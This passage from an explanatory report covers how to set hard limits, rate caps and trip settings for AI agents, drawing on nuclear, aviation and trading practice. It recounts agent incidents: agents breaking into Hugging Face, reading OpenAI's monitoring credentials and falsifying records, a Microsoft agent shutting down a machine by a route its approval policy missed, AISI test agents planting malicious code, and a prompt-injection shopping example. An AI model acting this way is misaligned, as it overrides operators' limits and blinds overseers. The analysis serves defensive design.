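| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Security staff found the intrusion, repaired the service and let the tests resume |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | |
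| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and, a day later, to connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the models from the family mainly responsible, the last of them on 29 July |

The agents broke into Hugging Face about three days after the new message board appeared on 8 July. OpenAI took about twelve days from that date to discover that its agents were responsible, by which time the attack had been over for a week.

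The number of agents comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found the message board. More than 50 had joined within a few hours of the first message. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. METR's investigators had access to so many of the agents' messages and records that they relied heavily on AI tools to read them. They also reconstructed many of the times, so the counts and hours are approximate.

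noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including 7,677 on Saturday 11 July. The count starts earlier than OpenAI's date for the break-in because it includes the agents' preparations. Forlini's (2026) *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* points out that most of the actions failed. A human attacker might have given up after far fewer attempts, but the agents could continue through thousands of failures because each new attempt took them little time.

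Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without help from OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort real signals from everyday noise. The attack ran over a weekend, and the company afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

At OpenAI the bigger problem was the decision whether to stop. People there had seen some of the forbidden behaviour more than six weeks before the break-in. The alert of 27 June led on-call staff to the message board, but they did not see it as a reason to stop. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its importance. A faster sensor would have changed little if the same people had received its alerts and judged them in the same way.

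OpenAI says its present system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have called in the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this claim after studying the incident, and recognising a known attack is easier than recognising a new one. Its new rule for the most severe alerts may be more useful, because it limits the time to decide and makes stopping the default. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

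Thirty minutes would have been a reasonable response time in July. Even on the busiest day, the agents averaged about 160 recorded actions per half hour, most of them unsuccessful. At Knight Capital, a thirty-minute response time would have allowed roughly $300 million of losses. A reasonable response time depends on how much damage the system can do before anyone responds, so an organisation can't simply copy one from somebody else's procedure.

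### How software differs from a machine

Several differences make software harder to stop in time:

- **It can jump.** A turbine that speeds up from 1,800 to 1,980 rpm has to pass through every speed in between, so a sensor can detect the danger on the way. An agent with new instructions may show the new behaviour in its very next action. The customer-service agent in the last section behaved normally for 60 rounds of its simulation before its sudden decline. If there is no intermediate stage, a trip that waits for a warning value will be too late, and the only protection is a check before the action takes effect.
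- **It can copy itself or be copied, and the copies share its faults.** When a power grid doubles in size, its inertia doubles too, but the largest likely failure may still be one power station. When a company doubles the number of identical agents, a fault in the model can affect all of them at once.
- **It can act in many places.** The agents in the July incident also used accounts at outside services other than Hugging Face. Closing one route doesn't necessarily close the rest, and stopping takes longer because somebody has to find every copy and every account first.
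- **A failure can feed itself.** In Denholm and colleagues' grid, falling frequency reduces demand and so slows its own fall. On the message board, each discovery gave the other agents more to work with, and more agents joined.
- **It can interfere with the sensors.** A turbine has no access to the wiring of its speed sensor. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents were able to read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including sensor credentials for its security monitoring tool. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it examined.

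But software has advantages that no turbine offers:

- **An operator can pause it.** A program can stop between two steps and stay there indefinitely. A reactor needs cooling after a shutdown, and an aircraft has to land. The pause applies only to the program, however. Knight still held billions of dollars of unwanted shares after its router stopped, and a stolen password stays valid until somebody changes it.
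- **An operator can restore it from a saved state.** OpenAI brought back the earlier GPT-4o in about a day. Nobody could do that for the turbine at Salem, which took months to repair. Restoring a system does not remove the cause of the failure, though. OpenAI's repairs in early July cleared the first message board, and the agents had a new one within days.
- **Investigators can replay it.** Hugging Face ran AI tools over a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed in hours what would normally have taken days. OpenAI ran a safety reviewer that it uses in its products on records of the July attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Engineers can test a proposed limit in the same way, on a real accident, without risking another one. Replaying the record is exact, but running the agents again may not be, since most of them choose partly at random.

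These advantages help mostly after somebody has decided to stop. They shorten the repair and improve the next response, but they don't slow the first failure.

Even stopping can take longer than expected. OpenAI reported that all systems based on the model family had been shut down by 23 July, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that an organisation should test whether its agents stop, including when they work as a group, before it gives them access to anything. Such a test also provides a measured stopping time for the inequality at the start of this section, where people otherwise tend to guess.

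### Delays that remain, and delays added on purpose

Software does run on physical equipment, which slows it to some extent. An agent needs computing capacity for every step. In the July incident, more agents joined the message board as OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July, and activity declined after many of their runs ended on 12 July. METR does not know why so many ended then, but the agents depended on computers that OpenAI could have switched off.

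Networks and outside services also have limits. Many services accept only a certain number of requests per minute, and a service without such a cap may break down under heavy traffic. On 4 July, for example, the agents' traffic overwhelmed an internal service, which slowed the agents down and triggered the alert that exposed the intrusion. Nobody should rely on these limits to slow a system down, because heavy traffic can slow the defenders too, as it did when Knight's monitoring screen fell behind.

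Some actions take effect late because an institution processes them slowly. A bank transfer may take a day to settle, and a supplier may not ship an order until the next morning. This delay helps only if the operator can still cancel the action. The delay before settlement did not help Knight, because its trades were binding as soon as they were executed.

Where no natural delay exists, an operator can add one, most simply by imposing a holding period. Suppose the purchasing company holds every payment for an hour, during which the manager can cancel it. If the manager takes 20 minutes to notice a bad payment, 10 to decide and 5 to cancel, there are 25 minutes to spare. If the manager checks the payments only once a day, an hour will usually be too short to stop a bad one.

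A rate limit lets each action through at once but restricts how many the system can take in a given time. In the earlier example, the manager received an alarm at $3,000 of daily spending, and the bank blocked everything above $5,000. If each order costs $50, the agent can place 40 orders after the alarm before the bank blocks it. At 20 orders a minute, the manager has two minutes to react. A limit of 10 orders an hour extends this to four hours.

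The limit has to apply to all copies of the agent combined. If ten copies each have their own allowance of 10 orders an hour, the four hours shrink to 24 minutes. The limit also has to restrict something that corresponds to harm. Ten orders an hour restricts little if one order can be for $2,000, because the agent could go from the alarm to the ceiling in a single step.

The operator bears the drawbacks of a delay every day, while the danger it guards against may never come. A one-hour hold may be acceptable for an agent that orders office supplies but would make one that trades shares useless. It makes sense to delay actions that are hard to undo, such as sending money or deleting files, and to let the agent read and draft at full speed. Commands that stop the agent or cancel its work should bypass the delay, since holding them would add to the response time.

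A deliberate delay is also less reliable than a spinning rotor, whose mass is always there. The delay is set in a configuration file, and anyone who can edit the file can reduce it to zero. If the agent or a hurried manager has that access, the operator can't count the delay as part of the available time.

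## Deciding whether a fixed limit is needed

A hard limit has a price. It blocks some legitimate work along with the harm, somebody has to maintain it, and people who find it too strict will look for ways around it. An operator therefore needs a reason to impose one. The usual reason combines three claims about a system:

1. It can do harm faster than people can respond.
2. It may change after its last test.
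3. Nobody can undo some of the harm, or not at a tolerable cost.

If all three are true, people watching the system will intervene too late, a good test record proves little, and repairs won't restore what was lost. The operator then needs a limit that acts automatically, takes effect before the action does, and doesn't depend on the system behaving as it did in testing.

If one of the claims is false, a simpler safeguard may be enough. An agent that drafts a weekly restocking plan for a manager to read on Monday can't act before she reviews it, so ordinary supervision will do. The AP1000 turbine's speed controller stays the same from day to day, so its test results still apply. Few language-model agents are that stable, even if the operator freezes their parameters. And when a coding agent works on a disposable copy of a program, the operator can discard the copy if something goes wrong.

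*AgentTrust* (2026) distinguishes chatbots from agents by whether the harm they do can be undone. A chatbot can replace a bad word with a better one, but generating new text doesn't bring back a deleted file or a password sent to a stranger. This is mostly right, though it makes text sound safer than it is. Grok's posts and GPT-4o's flattery did harm through words alone, which couldn't be taken back once people had read them.

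The three claims are best checked separately for each action, because an agent can pass for one action and fail for another. The purchasing agent needs an upper limit on its payments, for example, but can safely compare prices without one.

### Approval by a person

Human approval of each consequential action has an advantage over monitoring because it comes before the action. Even if an agent can place 20 orders a minute, none goes out until the manager agrees. She may also know things that nobody wrote into a rule, for example that a supplier is about to go bankrupt.

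When a manager has to approve a system's requests, the weak point is her attention. Lasso Security, which sells AI security software, cites data from the AI company Anthropic that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign of approval fatigue. The figure alone doesn't prove that, since most of the requests may have been fine. The share of dangerous requests that people refused would be more useful. Still, a manager who gets 40 prompts a day, nearly all harmless, will probably read the last few less carefully than the first.

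When an AI agent steps outside its job, human approval is much more common than automatic blocking. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* reports a survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Only 11% said they automatically block the agent, while 38% said they wait for a person to approve the action and 24% said they just log it.

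After a year of running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, Microsoft concluded that restriction was "only half the answer". If people have to approve every meaningful action, they are still operating the system one click at a time, and restricting what an agent may do doesn't make its permitted actions correct. In one case, the agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) after five safety checks. The logging service became unavailable after the third check, and the agent should have stopped. Instead, it matched the situation to a remembered case in which a shutdown had been safe, and it shut the machine down by a route that the approval policy did not cover.

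Microsoft still limits the agent in production, where it can read freely but needs approval for every change and can't delete anything. The company is now building a separate check that scores each proposed change on the operation, the target and the evidence for the change. The agent could then restart a disposable test machine without approval, but would need a person's approval to restart a critical system. Microsoft says this check is the least settled part of its design and gives no error rates.

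### Limits that adapt

Microsoft's planned check is one limit that adapts to circumstances. *It's a dimmer switch, not a kill switch* (Olivier, 2026) describes another, proposed by a security executive who would gradually reduce an agent's access while people fix the problem, so that "the lights never go fully dark". The case for adaptive limits is strong because a fixed value has to suit the worst day, which makes it too strict on every other day, and because an operator who can only choose between full access and none may hesitate to act.

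Whatever adjusts the limit can fail or be fooled. An agent that supplies the evidence for its own risk score may be able to gain more access that way, even unintentionally. A sensible compromise is to let software tighten a limit automatically but require a person to loosen it, with a fixed ceiling that neither can exceed. For instance, after one strange order, software might cut the purchasing agent's daily allowance from $5,000 to $500 until the finance department restores it. The bank's $5,000 ceiling would apply throughout.

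### Steering instead of stopping

Strict blocking can prevent so much legitimate work that many companies would switch it off. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tests a guard that checks an agent's tool calls against rules before they run. Across six kinds of work, the guard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 59.9% to 2.5%, but it also cut the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks from 60.2% to 24.3%.

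Steering is meant to provide the same protection with fewer drawbacks. When the agent proposes a forbidden action, the software blocks it and tells the agent what it could do instead. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy the same shirt again. To check out, the agent has to read its e-mail for a verification code, where it finds a planted message telling it to buy diet pills as well. The software records where each piece of data came from, so it can detect before the purchase goes through that the pills' product number came from an e-mail and not from the user's order history. It then blocks the purchase and directs the agent back to the order history.

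Summers and colleagues ran one model, Qwen3 235B, on a set of tasks with planted attacks. They kept the rules the same and varied only what happened after a violation:

| After a violation | Change in task success, compared with no defence | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The software ends the run | −36.2% | About 0% |
| The agent gets a generic warning and continues | −10.5% | About 0% |
| The agent learns which rule it broke and what data to use | +6.5% | About 0% |

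The experiment shows that most of this limit's downside came from what happened after the software blocked the forbidden action, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep the limit. It doesn't show that steering can replace a hard limit, because the software blocked the action in all three versions.

The near-zero attack rate calls for some caution. Many of the planted instructions were in the same documents as information the agent needed, so rules based on where data came from could not separate the two. In those cases, the researchers had a language model judge whether the text contained instructions, and an attacker could try to fool that model too. They also tested only one type of attack. In another set of tasks, overly strict rules made one model, Kimi K2.5, less successful than it was without protection.

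The security company Check Point has reported a similar result from its own experiments. According to ETN, a Finnish technology news site, offering the agent a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did without protection. This is only weak support for the university experiment, because ETN gives no figures, the tests took place in a research setting, and Check Point has a commercial interest in agent security.

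Check Point still recommends an immediate automatic stop if an attacker has hijacked the agent, but it recommends steering in the more common case, where the agent is too determined to finish its task. When a violation happens, the operator may not be able to tell which case it is. In the Hugging Face incident, ETN's example of excessive determination, the agents kept going through thousands of failures. Steering might have backfired there, because a helpful explanation of each block could have shown the agents what to try next.

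Steering also leaves the next decision to the model. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the agent receives feedback on a flagged action and chooses whether to refuse the task or revise the action. The feedback doesn't include how serious the problem is. Leaving this choice to the agent is safe only if the revised action has to pass the same check as the original, as it does in Summers and colleagues' system.

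### Repair afterwards

Most mistakes in an office are small, and fixing them takes less work than checking every action beforehand. The same approach can work for software agents. *$S^3$* (2026) includes a method called AIR, which inspects the state of the system after each tool call and, if it detects an incident, contains the damage and repairs it. This can catch harm that no one would have recognised from the command alone.

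Repair works where somebody notices the damage and can reverse it, so it does not help with leaked data. In one case, Microsoft's agent found a customer's password while investigating a problem. The agent repeated the password in its report and stored it in its memory with a reminder not to use it, which left the password in several places where nobody would think to look for it.

### Whether anyone may override the limit

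An operator who wants a firm limit still has to decide whether a person may exceed it in an emergency. Aircraft makers have disagreed about this for decades. The Airbus A320 was the first airliner with full flight-envelope protection: its computers block commands that would stall or overstress the aircraft, however hard the pilot pulls. The crew can override this protection only by switching the computers to a different set of control rules. On the Boeing 777, a pilot can exceed the limit by applying enough force to the controls.

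Airbus argues that a firm limit lets a pilot avoid a collision by pushing the stick all the way over and immediately getting the tightest turn the aircraft can safely make. Without the protection, most pilots would hold back, because few have ever flown at the design limit of 2.5 times normal gravity. When US Airways Flight 1549 lost both engines in 2009 and came down on the Hudson River, the captain could pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. A limit might also have saved American Airlines Flight 587, an older Airbus without this protection, which crashed in 2001 after the pilot's rudder movements broke off its tail fin.

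Some argue that pilots should be able to override limits because designers can't foresee every emergency. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 went into a near-vertical dive over the Pacific. The crew recovered by pulling an estimated 5.5 times normal gravity, more than twice the design limit, and damaged the tail. A hard limit would have greatly reduced their chances of recovering. Airbus replied that an A320 would never have entered the dive.

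Accidents also show what happens when a protection system gets bad data. In 2008 a faulty data unit caused the computers of Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The next year, ice probably blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, another Airbus. Its computers switched to rules without stall protection, and the crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. Boeing prefers to give pilots final authority, but in 2018 and 2019 an automatic system wrongly pushed two of its 737 MAX aircraft into dives, and the crashes killed 346 people. These few striking cases involve very different aircraft, so they can't show which approach is safer overall.

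The case for an override is usually weaker for AI agents than for pilots. Force works as an override for pilots because it takes effort and shows that they mean it. An agent can repeat a request thousands of times with almost no effort, so its persistence should never lift a limit. Any override should belong to a person and run through a channel that the agent can't use. Emergencies are also a weaker reason for an override in most software, because a blocked agent can usually wait, while an aircraft in a dive can't. They are a stronger reason when the agent runs something that becomes dangerous if left alone, such as a power grid.

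### What the national cyber agencies ask for

In May 2026 the cyber agencies of five countries published joint advice on what an organisation should do before it gives an agent authority. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, starts by asking whether the organisation needs an agent at all, since it might be able to simplify or drop the task. If it does use one, the agencies recommend that it:

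- use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access
- grant the minimum access for each task, with temporary credentials that expire when the job is done
- set constraints that the agent can't override, and prevent it from changing its own privileges
- require human approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, with people and not the agent deciding which actions those are
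- make the agent stop and refer uncertain cases to a person
- begin in a restricted environment and extend the agent's independence in stages, with a way to return to an earlier version
- test the plan for responding to incidents.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the UK agency also says an organisation should know, before deployment, who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. OpenAI's failure to stop its agents before the Hugging Face break-in shows why it matters to know who can stop an agent.

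The agencies clearly favour hard limits, but combine them with approval, adaptive limits and repair. They give no numbers, and their restriction to low-risk tasks excludes agents like Microsoft's, which works on live systems. According to the UK summary, an agent isn't ready if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. Nobody fully understands how a language model arrives at an action, so in practice organisations have to rely more on containment.

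### The list that nobody can write

A common objection to hard limits is that a general-purpose agent can do too many things for anyone to list the forbidden ones in advance. Check Point's Dan Karpati says "it's very hard to decide where the border lines are" for an agent that handles support tickets or screens job applicants (*How organisations can secure AI agents*, Computer Weekly, 2025).

He is right about limits on content, such as "give no harmful advice" or "send no misleading messages". Enforcing them requires interpreting the text, and whoever writes the rule has to anticipate many kinds of harm. Limits on resources and permissions don't need a list of harms, because the operator names what the agent may use and refuses everything else. A $5,000 ceiling on daily spending works whether the agent has been misled, has been hijacked or has misread a decimal point, so nobody has to predict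 which will happen. In its advice to companies, OpenAI likewise says that authorization controls must remain effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned.

In the LEANGUARD experiments, the guard worked better against attacks that needed a tool call than against those that didn't. In the medical tasks, three kinds of direct attack needed a tool call, for example to order unnecessary tests, and the guard reduced their success rates to 0%. The other five kinds still succeeded between 21.4% and 37.0% of the time. Across the whole study, the success rate of attacks that needed no tool call fell only from 41.0% to 30.2%. In the 289 runs where an attack got past the version of the guard that also gave feedback, the guard had let through no calls that changed anything.

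Permissions also leave gaps, because an agent can misuse the powers it needs to do its job. *Sapien* (2026) measures this on 212 attacks that misuse tools the task requires. It assumes that a hijacked agent will do anything its policy allows, which is the right assumption for judging a hard limit. A plain list of allowed tools blocked 32.4% of the attacks. Rules that also depended on the task and on earlier steps, such as permission to send e-mail only to the person who wrote first, blocked 64.6%. In 84% of the remaining attacks, the harm came from the meaning of the content, usually something the agent wrote. For example, an agent that is allowed to answer customers can give them false answers.

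The objection shows that hard limits can't cover everything, but it isn't a reason to avoid limits on money, data, network access and the number of running copies. Those limits cap the damage even if every judgement about content is wrong.

### A decision procedure

The arguments above lead to a series of steps:

1. List every effect the system can have before a person acts on its output. Go by its permissions and not by its past behaviour, because the behaviour may change.
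2. For each effect, ask whether someone would notice the damage and could fully undo it at a tolerable cost. If so, cap the total amount and rely on repair.
3. If not, compare the measured response time with the time to harm. If people can reliably step in first, use approval or a holding period.
4. If they can't, impose a hard limit on a permission or a quantity. If the harm lies only in content, use filters and human review, but don't count them as a hard limit. If the remaining risk is too high, withhold the authority.
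5. Check whether stopping would itself be dangerous. If so, prepare a fallback before the system starts.
6. Repeat the steps whenever the system gets a new tool, permission or model.

An assistant that only drafts text needs no trip if a person reads each draft and decides whether to send it, because the assistant then has no effects of its own. The company is protected because the assistant has no permission to send anything, and that restriction should be enforced technically rather than by an instruction in the prompt. The drafts can still contain bad advice, so the reader has to be someone who can recognise it. If a developer adds a "send" tool, the company has to start again at step 1.

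An agent that can alter a live database needs different rules for different commands. Restoring a backup may undo a bad change, but it also wipes out every good change made since, and customers may already have acted on the wrong data. Small edits with a complete history can go ahead under a cap on the number of records per hour. Larger changes should wait for approval. The database should block the agent's account from permanently deleting anything, and the backups should be somewhere that account can't reach. Reading can also do harm, because nobody can recall customer records once they have left the company, so the agent also needs a hard limit on where it can send data.

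The case for hard limits is strongest for a factory robot whose controller keeps learning. The arm can hit someone in a fraction of a second, nobody can undo the injury, and the controller keeps changing after it has been tested. Separate equipment should limit the arm's speed, force and reach, whatever the controller has learned. These limits work without a list of forbidden movements, but they depend on reliable sensors, as the airliner accidents show. Engineers also have to plan how the arm stops, since it may drop its load if it loses power.

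## Choosing what to limit and setting the value

An operator setting a hard limit on an agent has to choose which quantity to limit and what value to set. The quantity is easier to get wrong, though people tend to argue about the value. A limit of $5,000 per payment still lets an agent spend $250,000 in fifty payments, and lowering the limit to $4,000 only reduces that total to $200,000. Once the operator has chosen the right quantity, they can set the value mostly with arithmetic that nuclear engineers have used for decades.

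### What makes a quantity worth limiting

A good quantity passes three tests:

1. Something outside the learned component measures it.
2. It moves before the harm does, early enough for the response to finish in time.
3. The system can't keep within the limit and still cause the harm.

The bank's record of payments is a better measure of the purchasing agent's spending than the agent's own report after each task, because the record doesn't depend on the model. The report is another output of the model, so whatever made the spending go wrong may make the report wrong too.

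Customer complaints are a good sign that an agent has gone wrong, but they arrive days later, too late to trigger a trip. Even a fast sensor can be too late if it is in the wrong place. According to one set of reactor specifications in the NRC's files, one temperature trip protects the core only if the disturbance is slow compared with the roughly four seconds that water takes to travel from the core to the temperature detectors.

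A limit on how often a system acts may not limit the harm it does. Suppose a company worries about wrongful refunds and caps them at 100 a day. An agent can stay within that cap while refunding $5,000 each time. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to get around the rule. If its training or memory favours refunds, it could make each one larger, because the cap restricts only their number.

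### Six candidates

| Quantity | What measures it | Does it move before the harm? | Harm still possible within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Bank or payment service | Yes, if the count includes payments on their way out | Anything that costs nothing, such as leaking data |
| Rate of actions | The service that receives them | Yes, if the harm takes many actions | One large action, or many slow ones |
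| Permissions | The software that grants access | No measurement needed; the action fails | Misuse of the access the agent does have |
| Network destinations | A firewall | No measurement needed; the connection fails | Harm through an approved site |
| Number of copies | The system that starts them | Usually | Whatever the permitted copies can do |
| Score from a monitoring model | A second learned model | Sometimes | Anything the second model fails to recognise |

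A spending cap suits financial harm because it measures the harm directly, but it does not stop an agent from e-mailing customer records to a stranger. Limiting the rate of actions mainly gives people time to respond, and it works best alongside a cap on the size of each action.

Limits on permissions and network destinations don't require the operator to set a value, because an agent either can reach the payroll system or it can't. Response time doesn't matter either. These are therefore the first limits to use wherever the agent doesn't need the access. Where it does, they are too coarse, and the operator has to add a limit on some quantity.

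A cap on the number of copies rarely prevents harm by itself, but other limits depend on it. An allowance of $500 per copy does little to limit the company's total risk until someone also limits how many copies may run.

A monitoring model reads what the agent does and rates how suspicious it looks. It can catch a false statement to a customer, which a count of money or actions would miss. But it is the weakest of the six as a basis for a hard limit. The monitor is also a learned component, and its input includes the agent's text, so the same deceptive web page may mislead both. Its score can also jump from 0.1 to 0.9 in a single action, so there is no way to calculate how far below the dangerous level the trip setting should be.

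Scores also cause false trips. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of them, staff will face 50 false trips a day and will probably soon raise the threshold. A score is more useful for raising alarms or holding doubtful actions until a person has looked at them, with firm limits on money and access in case the monitor misses something.

### Harm in small pieces

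An agent can stay under a limit at every step and still do the harm the limit was meant to prevent. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $4,800 to the same destination five times in a row. One such transfer is normal, but five move $24,000 in the pattern people use to keep each payment below a reporting threshold. A check that looks at each request alone will approve all five, and the agent never exceeds its authority.

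Marín and Chaudhary propose statistical software that searches an agent's history for such patterns. They have built it but not yet measured how well it works. For money, a running total is simpler and would probably catch most of them. If the company allows at most $10,000 a week to any one recipient, its bank will refuse the third transfer.

The total has to include all the harm, however it is divided. If a $5,000 daily limit resets at midnight, the purchasing agent could spend $5,000 at 11:55 PM and another $5,000 ten minutes later. Limiting spending over any 24-hour period prevents this. Like a rate limit, the total must also cover all copies of the agent combined.

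Limits over different lengths of time catch different failures. *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends separate budgets for each cycle of an agent's loop, each task and each day. The first catches a single runaway loop, the second catches too much work on one request, and the third catches heavy use that goes on for hours. AWS designed these budgets to control spending and gives no figures for how well they work, but the same structure fits other kinds of harm. Marín and Chaudhary cite a laboratory test in which some agents got stuck in loops that lasted nine days. Such a loop may never exceed an hourly limit, but a cap on the whole task would end it.

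Many small steps can also shift the baseline used to judge the next one. Brokers often split a large order into small "child" orders. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that supervises US brokers, suggests comparing the child orders with the market price when the first one went out, so that the firm sees their combined effect. If a firm instead lets each order move the latest price by up to 1%, 20 orders that each raise it by 0.5% would all pass, and the price would end up more than 10% higher.

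Things can be added up only if they share a unit. There is no way to total a misleading e-mail, a changed password and a deleted log, even though together they may amount to an attack. For this kind of harm, the operator has to rely on permissions and human review.

### The limit that wasn't there

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, had agents attempt a cyber-security challenge on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

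Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and 17 of the actions. The other two actions came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate of ten runs in 122 is a poor guide to how often agents would do this elsewhere. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters, and in some runs an error in the task description led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge by the intended route.

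AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and they did not break out of their test environment. AISI had judged the risk of this access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. The behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

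Limiting most of the quantities in the table would not have helped. Nineteen actions in about four days is slower than an office worker's pace, so no plausible rate limit would have taken effect. One agent did most of it, so a cap on copies would have changed little. A limit on network destinations would probably have blocked much of the activity. However, a reasonable list of allowed download sites might have included GitHub, where the agent tried to plant its code, because GitHub also hosts many ordinary tools. The agents only needed to read from such sites, so the limit would have had to allow reading and block posting.

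AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations. It now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and it is adding live monitoring that can block actions outside the task. A review of existing limits would have missed this gap because there was no limit to review. It is better to start by listing everything the agent's permissions allow. For each entry, the operator can record either a limit or the reason for having none, with a date to review that reason.

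### How nuclear plants derive a trip setting

Engineers at US nuclear plants set limits by working backwards from the damage they want to prevent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company applying for a licence proposes its own safety limits and trip settings and must submit a summary of its reasons.

ISA, a professional society for measurement and control, describes the calculation in two steps in *Methodologies for the Determination of Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2000). First, engineers model the worst accidents the plant must withstand, including how fast heat and pressure build up and how long the instruments take to respond. This gives the analytical limit, the value by which protection must start. The model normally treats the instruments as perfectly accurate, so the second step is to work out how far off the real instruments could be and set the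 trip at least that far short of the analytical limit.

Such calculations use specific response times. In one table in the NRC's files, the required response time is less than 1.15 seconds for high coolant pressure and less than 0.58 seconds for low coolant flow.

Measurement error needs a definition too, because the largest conceivable error is usually too big to be useful. Under the standard that the NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses, a bound should cover at least 95% of random errors, and there should be enough data to be 95% confident that it does. An engineer who doesn't know how the errors are distributed can use the largest of 59 independent test errors as the bound, because the chance that all 59 fall among the smallest 95% of errors is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. If there isn't enough data, the standard calls for a cautious estimate with a written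 justification.

Instruments also drift between calibrations. The NRC describes a long-running disagreement about a sensor that may drift by 0.25% of its range in six months but has to run for 24 months. Adding the drifts for the four six-month periods gives 1%. If the drift in each period is random and independent, statisticians would instead take the square root of the sum of the squared drifts, which gives 0.5%.

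The same choice arises with software. Suppose a company adds up its refunds from four regional ledgers, each of which may be wrong by $500. If the errors are independent, the combined allowance is $1,000. But if all four ledgers run the same code, one bug can cause errors in the same direction in all of them, and the allowance should be $2,000.

Some trips respond to how fast a reading rises as well as how high it is. A table of settings for one reactor, also in the NRC's files, gives its overpower trip a ceiling of 110%, a rate of 10.6% a minute and a step of 9.8%. A reactor running at half power can therefore trip on a sudden rise while still far below the ceiling. It may be worth stopping an agent in the same way if it normally issues $200 of refunds an hour and suddenly issues $2,000, even if its daily total is still low.

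### The general form and a worked example

For a quantity that grows towards a limit, the two steps reduce to one line:

trip setting = hard limit − (greatest rate × response time) − measurement error

The product in the brackets is the overshoot, which is how much the quantity can still grow after it passes the setting. Response time here is the time from that moment until the growth stops, including any delay in the reading.

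Physics determines the maximum rate in a reactor, but in software the operator has to impose one. The fastest rate observed in an agent is no substitute, because the agent may change afterwards. If nothing enforces a limit, the maximum is whatever rate the computers and the receiving service can handle.

Suppose a company lets an agent issue refunds and has decided that it can lose at most $50,000 in a day. Nobody can tell straight away which refunds are wrongful, so the trip counts all of them. Ten copies of the agent are running, and the payment service limits each copy to 40 refunds a minute of at most $30 each. The total takes a minute to update, and the service takes another 30 seconds to block the agents' account, so the response time is 90 seconds. The total may be wrong by $2,000.

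- Greatest rate: 10 × 40 × $30 = $12,000 a minute
- Overshoot: $12,000 × 1.5 minutes = $18,000
- Trip setting: $50,000 − $18,000 − $2,000 = $30,000

The setting must also be high enough for ordinary work. If the company refunds $22,000 on its busiest days, $30,000 leaves some room. More copies use up that room quickly:

| Copies | Greatest rate per minute | Overshoot | Trip setting |
|---|---|---|---|
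| 10 | $12,000 | $18,000 | $30,000 |
| 14 | $16,800 | $25,200 | $22,800 |
| 20 | $24,000 | $36,000 | $12,000 |
| 100 | $120,000 | $180,000 | None works |

With 20 copies, the formula still gives a setting, but the agent would trip it on a busy day even if it had done nothing wrong. With 100 copies, the overshoot alone is more than three times the hard limit, so even a trip at the first dollar would come too late.

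The company then has to change one of the other terms. It could go back to ten copies, or keep all 100 and have the payment service limit their combined refunds to 400 a minute. It could cut the response time from 90 seconds to 9, which also brings the overshoot back to $18,000. Or it could check each refund against the remaining allowance before paying it.

The calculation depends on accurate inputs. If the $30 maximum is only an instruction in the agent's prompt and the payment service would pay $3,000, ten copies can pay out up to $1.2 million a minute. If the service takes five minutes to block the account, the response time rises to six minutes and ten copies can overshoot by $72,000. The company should therefore measure the response time under heavy load and use that figure. It should also trip the agents if the total stops updating, for the same reason that the AP1000 turbine trips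 when two speed inputs fail.

### A check before each action

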